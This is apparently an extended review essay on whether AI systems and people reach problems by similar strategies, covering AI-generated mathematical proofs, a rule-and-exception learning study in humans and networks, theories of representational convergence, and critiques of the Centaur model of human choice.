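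Khanna, Putterman and Song proved this. Their main device is called Find and Project, and Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, describes a refined version. Roughly, it replaces the original problem with a limited number of comparisons and a set of smaller spanning-tree problems, which the algorithm solves in the same way. Suppose the comparisons come to at most *C* per link, and the smaller problems together contain a fraction *r* of the original *m* links. The total is then at most

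*Cm* + *Cm* · *r* + *Cm* · *r*² + … = *Cm* / (1 − *r*)

which stays proportional to *m* as long as *r* is a fixed number below 1. If *r* is one half, the repetition only doubles the work. In Bosagh Zadeh's version, *r* is below 0.0028, so the smaller problems add very little.

The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), with minimal intellectual input from people. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. The paper's clarity is therefore partly their work, and a text comparison like Ding's couldn't separate their contribution from the model's.

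The AI-generated part supplies the missing step in Pettie and Ramachandran's argument, so it fits into a plan that people already had. Other researchers built on it within days. One showed that 944 comparisons per link are always enough, and Bosagh Zadeh reduced this to 5.824. An argument wholly foreign to people would probably have taken longer to improve, unless AI did much of that work as well.

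### Strange and familiar proofs

Dana Moshkovitz, who had tried to prove the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, reacted very differently to OpenAI's proof of it. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the best known methods do. Attempts to prove it rely on codes, which write information redundantly so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few places. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, published the next day, Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". It used neither the "long code" nor the "short code" familiar to specialists. She still thought there might be a proof using the half-space code, which she considers natural.

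This is good evidence that the argument differed from what at least one expert would have tried. But Moshkovitz wrote on the evening the proof came out, and she found the paper so badly written that she needed GPT-6 Astra to piece together its claims. Poor writing can make an idea look stranger than it is, so mathematicians may come to find the new code natural once someone explains it well.

Two proofs from November look more familiar, although they didn't use the approach people had planned. They concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. There are fast methods for calculating the determinant of a large table. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent.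 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of this conjecture on the same day.

Neither of the models' proofs uses the main human plan, a long-running programme called Geometric Complexity Theory that aimed at a central part of the problem. According to Aaronson, who stressed how little he yet understood, the two proofs look similar. Both use an elaborate kind of compression and end with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation constructs something that differs from the first item on a list in the first position, from the second item in the second position, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Mathematicians have used this technique since the nineteenth century, so the models still relied on a standard human method.

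### Parallel attempts and wide recall

Nobody has tested why AI proofs differ from human ones where they do, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses. The most obvious one based on hardware is that a company can run many attempts at once. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A person who needed a month for each attempt would take 25 years, and so would try only the most promising routes. A system that can also try unpromising routes should sometimes succeed with constructions that an expert would have dismissed, such as the strange new code. Mathematicians work in parallel too, but they are slow to share ideas and rarely publish their failures.

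Fast hardware also makes very long arguments possible. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. One person writing 100 lines a day would need more than 470 years to produce that much. But the length of the code doesn't show how complicated the main idea is, especially if AI-written formal proofs are longer than they need to be.

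Wide recall could explain why the AI accounts connected more fields. A model has trained on much of the published literature, while a specialist reads a small part of it. This explanation combines hardware, which can store that much, with experience. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a public register of AI work on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Among results with little human involvement, 57 problems had no identified comparable literature, 37 had comparable literature that people already knew of, and 24 had comparable literature that people found only afterwards. In those 24 cases, the model may have recalled a forgotten result or rediscovered it independently, and the register doesn't show which.

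*AI co-mathematician* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 that searches the literature and works in several parallel streams. On 100 research-level problems, the system did significantly better than a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini Deep Think. In one case it retrieved the exact theorems it needed from published papers. In another, about tilings, it turned the question into a logic puzzle for a standard program to solve, whereas the single requests produced attempts at a harder, purely theoretical solution. The extra tools can therefore change the strategy as well as the score. But the system differed from a single request in several ways at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of parallel work from that of recall. It also included no human participants.

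### Training on checkable answers

Developers also train models by rewarding answers that pass an automated check. If a proof earns the same reward whether it starts from definitions or cites a well-known theorem, the reward does not favor the version that people find easier to follow or reuse. This could explain both the ground-up proofs of Euclid and the badly explained proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

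When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its proofs moved closer to Euclid's by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which is negligible. Presenting the earlier theorems in a separate table helped slightly more. A missing instruction therefore doesn't fully explain the style, but the experiment doesn't show that rewards for correct answers caused it.

The researchers suggest instead that the difference arises because people establish theorems partly to save mental effort later, whereas the models treated everything on the list as equally available. This is close to Griffiths's view that people use subgoals because their computation is limited, and it would mean the difference comes from hardware. To test these explanations, developers could train otherwise identical models, rewarding some only for correct proofs and others also for short proofs that reuse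 known theorems. If the second group still built proofs from the ground up, the reward would probably not be the cause.

The number of attempts would have to be the same for both groups, because parallel attempts and automatic checking make each other more useful. Three hundred attempts are of little use if a mathematician has to spend a month reading each one, but a proof checker can pick out the one that works.

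## When people and networks arrive at the same strategy

Some of the earlier cases also showed similarities, such as number representations that repeat every ten and object groupings that image networks share with the visual cortex. One of the closest matches comes from a much simpler task than proving theorems, in which people and small neural networks learned to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad.

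### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to classify bugs as good or bad. The bugs differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae, and each feature had two forms, so there were eight bugs. A rule based on one feature, such as round wings meaning good and double wings meaning bad, worked for six of them. The answer was reversed for the other two, for example the two with a striped body and curled antennae. Participants had to discover this by guessing and seeing whether they were right, over 240 trials in five blocks. They then classified each bug twice without feedback.

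Everyone saw the same number of exceptions in total, arranged in one of three orders. In the rule-first order, exceptions rose from none in the first block to half of the trials in the last. The exceptions-first order reversed this. In the mixed order, a quarter of the trials in every block were exceptions. The researchers trained one network for each person, on exactly the trials that person had seen. Each network had three inputs, 32 units in the middle and one output, and it adjusted its weights after every trial.

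The researchers inferred strategies from the answers. They distinguished five: the rule with its exceptions, the rule alone, some other rule based on one feature, always giving the same answer, and guessing. For each learner and block, they chose the strategy with the lowest value of

score = −2 log *L* + log *N*

where *L* is the probability of the learner's answers under that strategy, allowing for a constant rate of slips, and *N* is the number of trials. The second term is a penalty for fitting the slip rate, which guessing doesn't have. Suppose a block has 36 ordinary trials and 12 exceptions, and someone gets 33 of the ordinary trials and 3 of the exceptions right. The rule alone predicts 42 of the 48 answers and scores 40. The rule with its exceptions predicts 36 answers and scores 58, while guessing scores 67. The method would therefore classify this person as using the rule alone.

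### How closely the strategies matched

In the final test, the learners divided as follows:

| Training order | Learners | Rule with exceptions | Rule alone | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule first | People | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Rule first | Networks | 51% | 19% | 29% |
| Mixed | People | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| Mixed | Networks | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Exceptions first | People | 19% | 57% | 24% |
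| Exceptions first | Networks | 29% | 58% | 13% |

Both people and networks learned the exceptions most often when the rule came first and least often when the exceptions came first. In the mixed order, both also went through a stage where they got the exceptions wrong more often than chance, because they were applying the rule to them.

Across the experiment, each strategy's share among the networks differed by an average of 9.1 percentage points from its share among people trained in the same order. When the researchers randomly reassigned the networks to the three orders, the difference was typically 12.0 points, and it was never as low as 9.1 in 5,000 reassignments. Training order therefore has a real effect, but matching it removed only about a quarter of the difference. Much of the resemblance that order doesn't explain probably arises because learners tend to find the rule first in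 any order.

People and networks matched less closely in other respects. Compared with the mixed order, rule-first training raised the share of people who learned the exceptions by 21 percentage points, but the share of networks by only 10. It also made people more accurate on the ordinary bugs but networks slightly less accurate. The networks partly forgot the rule as exceptions became more common, and an extra block of mixed trials removed this loss. Rule-first training also produced the smallest share of people who used neither version of the rule, but the largest share of networks that used neither. The differences among people could be due to chance.

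The researchers had also tuned the networks to resemble people. They chose the learning rate and amount of internal noise that best reproduced people's average accuracy, and replaced 30% of the networks' answers with guesses. Rule-first training helped with exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings they tried, so the tuning didn't create that effect, but it probably did make the networks' mix of strategies more like people's.

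### Unlearning a simple rule

Rubruck and colleagues' explanation is that learners first have to escape from a rule that is too simple. Early in training, the network's middle layer comes to represent little except the feature that the rule uses. The other features then hardly affect the output, so correcting errors hardly changes their weights. Rule-first training seems to help the network bring them back. To measure this, the researchers used

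effective dimensions = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the layer's activity in one independent direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3 if it is spread evenly over three.

If the explanation is right, rule-first training should help more when a learner has more to unlearn. The researchers tested this by first training new networks on a different set of bugs. Some networks learned a rule based on one feature, which left them with 1.09 effective dimensions. Others learned a rule that combined two features, which left them with 2.93. Rule-first training then improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points in the first group and 1.8 in the second. When the researchers froze the middle layer so that only the output weights could change, the benefit was about 11 points in both groups. This is good evidence that, in the networks,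 the difference between the groups depends on changes in the middle layer.

A further 1,027 people showed the predicted pattern. With a one-feature rule, 42% of those trained in the mixed order and 79% of those trained rule-first were using the rule with its exceptions by the last block. With a two-feature rule, the figures were 51% and 73%. Because the researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, this is one of the few experiments to test directly how experience shapes strategies in both people and networks. The evidence that people's representations change in the same way is indirect because it comes from reaction times.

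Reaction times also suggest a difference between people and the network. In the mixed order, people took about 8% longer on exceptions than on ordinary bugs by the third block, and about 11% longer by the fourth. Rubruck and colleagues note that this would make sense if people were recalling exceptions from memory instead of applying the rule. The network passes every bug through the same two layers, so it has no extra step for exceptions. The researchers use "strategy" to mean a pattern of answers, and people and networks may have learned the same pattern by different internal steps.

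### Hard tasks and the number of solutions

In 2024 Cao and Yamins proposed a general reason to expect agreement, which they called the contravariance principle. For networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that succeed are more likely to be alike. A harder task rules out some strategies, but it doesn't necessarily leave only one. For example, many methods can sort four items. If a laptop has an hour to sort a billion items, bubble sort is too slow, but merge sort and quicksort would both still work.

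Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of the principle for networks with similar layouts. They begin with two networks whose activity is related by weighted sums at two neighbouring layers, as in the formulas that predict brain cells from network units. They then show that many individual units must also match, apart from a change of scale. The proof relies on the rule that each unit applies to its sum. If a unit replaces negative sums with zero, its output has a kink at zero, and a one-to-one linear formula can't remove that kink. For the two networks to remain linearly related at the next layer, their kinks have to line up. The share of units with an exact match is at least

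*m*/*d*

where *d* is the number of units in the layer, and *m* is the smallest number that a network of this design must use there to solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80% must match. If a layer has 4,096 units and the task requires 200, the theorem guarantees a match for only about 5%.

Further theorems show that if two minimal networks are linearly related at the last layer, their earlier layers are linearly related too. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that "convergent evolution is probably inevitable". The theorems don't establish this for real systems, because large models probably have many more units than they need and the brain's loops don't fit the layered design. The evidence from vision is also mixed, since the most accurate image networks match the inferotemporal cortex less well than some less accurate ones do. A defender could reply that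 labelling photographs isn't hard enough to force a single solution, but this is hard to test because *m* would be difficult to calculate for a large network.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that the task alone doesn't determine the strategy, because many kinds of network could in principle solve it in many ways. They think a few physical limits narrow the choice, especially that nerve cells can't fire at a negative rate and that firing and strong connections use energy. A minimal example is a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. To multiply by 6, it could use 2 and 3, 6 and 1, or infinitely many other pairs. Suppose training also penalises strong connections by adding *a*² + *b*² to the error. The first pair adds 13 and the second adds 37. The lowest penalty for any pair that multiplies to 6 is 12,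 and only two pairs reach it, with *a* and *b* both √6 or both −√6.

If this is right, hardware can lead people and networks to similar strategies as well as different ones, because developers often train networks with penalties that resemble the brain's energy limits. Whittington and Dorrell say their thesis is far from proven, particularly for vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

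Another argument for convergence starts from the fact that all these systems learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks with different training data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", as quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). They named the idea after Plato, who held that what we perceive is an imperfect copy of ideal forms.

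In their account, a network represents events by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things appear together with how often they would by chance. Suppose dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes. By chance, they would appear together in 1%. If they appear together in 5%, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. Photographs and written descriptions both reflect this pattern, so a network trained on either could learn to place dogs and leads close together.

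The main evidence for convergence is that better models agree more about which items are similar. Researchers list each item's nearest neighbours in two models and count how many appear on both lists. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with this measure, and that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. Gröger and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises it, some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations grows.

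*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds an objection from philosophy, the disjunction problem. A unit that responds to dogs and to foxes at dusk might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk". Measures of correlation can't show which is correct. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models share a structure of meanings but rejects the Platonic explanation, on the grounds that the probabilities of events in the world are not themselves a representation, so representations could not converge to them.

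Some of the agreement may also come from shared architecture. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied networks that predict how a simulated scene will change after an action. Networks that processed the images with transformers developed more similar representations during training, while one that used a ResNet diverged from them. The study covered only five simulated tasks, but it suggests that the world alone doesn't determine the representations that networks learn.

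Two systems can represent the same things as similar and still use that information for different kinds of reasoning. Whittington and Dorrell give an example from rodents exploring an enclosure. A standard statistical summary makes the activity of two kinds of brain cell, place cells and grid cells, look very similar. Yet they argue that place cells serve memory, while grid cells help the animal learn spatial patterns that apply elsewhere. Among AI systems, Fu and colleagues (2026) found number patterns with a period of ten in every network they tested, but the last digit could be read reliably from only some of them.

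### Following rules without containing them

Many cognitive scientists have held that human thought is symbolic, meaning that the mind applies rules to discrete symbols, as in logic or grammar. In a classic 1988 argument for this view, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn said that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this ability automatically, because it can put the same symbols into different roles. They argued that the neural networks of the time did not have it automatically.

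Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this kind of evidence no longer shows that human minds work by manipulating symbols, because networks without built-in symbols now show the same abilities. Modern networks combine familiar parts in new ways and produce sentences they have never seen. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Networks can also learn rules from a few examples if researchers first train them on many similar learning problems.

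Griffiths and colleagues still think symbolic rules are useful for describing the problem a mind or network solves, which is Marr's top level of analysis. For example, the rules of arithmetic explain why 95 is the right answer to 36 + 59, but not how Claude reached it, since researchers found no step that carries a 1.

The same caution applies to claims about people. When someone draws a valid conclusion, their brain might be closely approximating the rules of logic, with occasional errors, rather than containing something like those rules. People do make such errors, and Griffiths and colleagues cite studies in which neural networks reproduced people's mixture of rule-following and error better than purely symbolic models did.

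The argument doesn't show that people lack symbols, and Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that it does. A network could develop a symbolic system during training, and researchers have found some components that copy or compare items almost regardless of their content. Networks also seem to need training data produced by symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. Networks trained on roughly the amount of language a child hears still have weak symbolic abilities. People may therefore start with an inductive bias towards rules, while networks have to acquire one from data. Griffiths and colleagues recommend training networks on more child-like experience and examining how they carry out symbolic tasks internally.

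### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

If similar behaviour can come from different processes, a model that predicts people very well might still work differently from them. The best-known test case is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each person's session as text, and Centaur learned to predict the next choice. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in all but one of the experiments.

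Binz and colleagues called this a first step towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replied that it leads instead to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. O'Grady (2025) reported other critics' objections that Centaur could recall more digits and respond faster than people can. These failures suggest that Centaur learned to reproduce the effects of human limits in familiar experiments without having those limits.

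Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the mistake of inferring a human process from human-like output the "ascription fallacy". They studied a game in which a player picks one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then picks an alien who may give them treasure. A player can repeat choices that led to treasure, or can also consider where each rocket usually goes. The researchers compared Centaur with general language models that had no training on Psych-101 but could look up information about the game. The table gives the average error, −log *p*, in predicting people's choices.

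| Predictor | Average error | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Best general model, with information about the game | 0.54 | 58% |
| Psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a fit close to Centaur's doesn't require a human-like process. But the general models could look up which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which people playing the game couldn't know. When the researchers removed this information, the errors of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the error from guessing. The researchers also estimated the general models' probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, so the comparison with Centaur is approximate.

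They also argue that Centaur meets only one of four requirements for playing the game as people do. It keeps earlier events available, but it has no human-like memory limit, doesn't update its weights during play, and has no explicit step for working out where a rocket will probably lead. The researchers inferred the last point from Centaur's architecture, without intervening in its activity. That inference is risky because Leela's chess network turned out to represent future moves within a single forward pass. The ascription fallacy is still an error, but the paper gives little direct evidence about the process Centaur uses.

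Removing information from the input is a better way to find out what a model relies on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four experiments with a command to always answer J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models did, though less well than with the real instructions. Liu and Ding take this as a sign that it relies on statistical cues in the records. However, Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the records still showed them choosing other keys, so it was reasonable for it to ignore the command.

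In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and replaced the details of what participants saw and what feedback they received with generic wording. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models weren't relying only on patterns in earlier choices. But on 18 experiments outside Psych-101, only three of the 14 beat the best model that had received no training on human choices. If the models had learned the processes behind people's choices, their advantage should have carried over to new experiments more reliably.

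Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, and so how much a theory still has to explain. Centaur's developers used it in a similar way to study how people choose between two products rated by four experts. They compared Centaur's predictions with those of a rule generated by another language model, in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted choices better, especially when people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The developers then replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted mixture of the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability, and the new rule fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. Unlike Centaur, the rule describes a process that psychologists can test in people.
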